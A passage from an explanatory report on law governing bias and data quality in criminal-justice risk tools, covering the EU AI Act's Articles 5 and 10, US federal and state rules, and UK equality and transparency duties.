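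Article 10 sets no minimum number of records and no limit on differences between groups, but it requires the data to suit the people and the place where the agency will use the system. This would count against using a national model in a very different local court. The article comes closest to addressing label bias by requiring developers to state what the data is supposed to measure. Developers who write "offending" but have only arrest records can then see that their data measures something else. The article also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without that exception, many developers could not run the checks described here.

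Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. A tool that relies on convictions can therefore remain legal, as a high-risk system. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because it concerns predictions about individuals.

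The Act as passed applied Article 10 to high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027. An agency can find the date that applies to it in the amended text. The original Act also gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless the developer significantly changes their design. Older tools can therefore remain exempt from the data rules for years after the rules apply to new ones.

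### Duties in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States has no equivalent law for state courts, which handle most criminal cases. The First Step Act requires yearly tests of PATTERN, but only federal prisons use that tool. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, required federal agencies to test AI before using it as a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people, and to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The memorandum doesn't bind states or counties.

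A 2019 California law requires pretrial agencies to validate their risk tools at least every three years. Idaho passed a law the same year that opens the data and records behind a pretrial tool to public inspection, so a company can't withhold them as trade secrets. But even a strict reporting rule depends on how agencies record ethnicity. Self-identification is the preferred method under federal standards, which since 2024 have called for a single race and ethnicity question that allows several answers. State and local justice agencies don't have to follow these standards, as Finlay and colleagues point out.

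In England and Wales, section 95 of the Criminal Justice Act 1991 requires the government to publish information that helps people in the justice system avoid discrimination. The Ministry of Justice publishes ethnicity statistics to meet this duty, but the duty doesn't require results for each risk tool. Central government departments must publish a description of certain algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and police forces may do so voluntarily.

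The Equality Act 2010 has had a more direct effect. It requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races and sexes. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using facial recognition without doing enough to check whether the software was biased. The force said it could not examine the training data because the manufacturer kept it secret, but the court did not accept this as an excuse.
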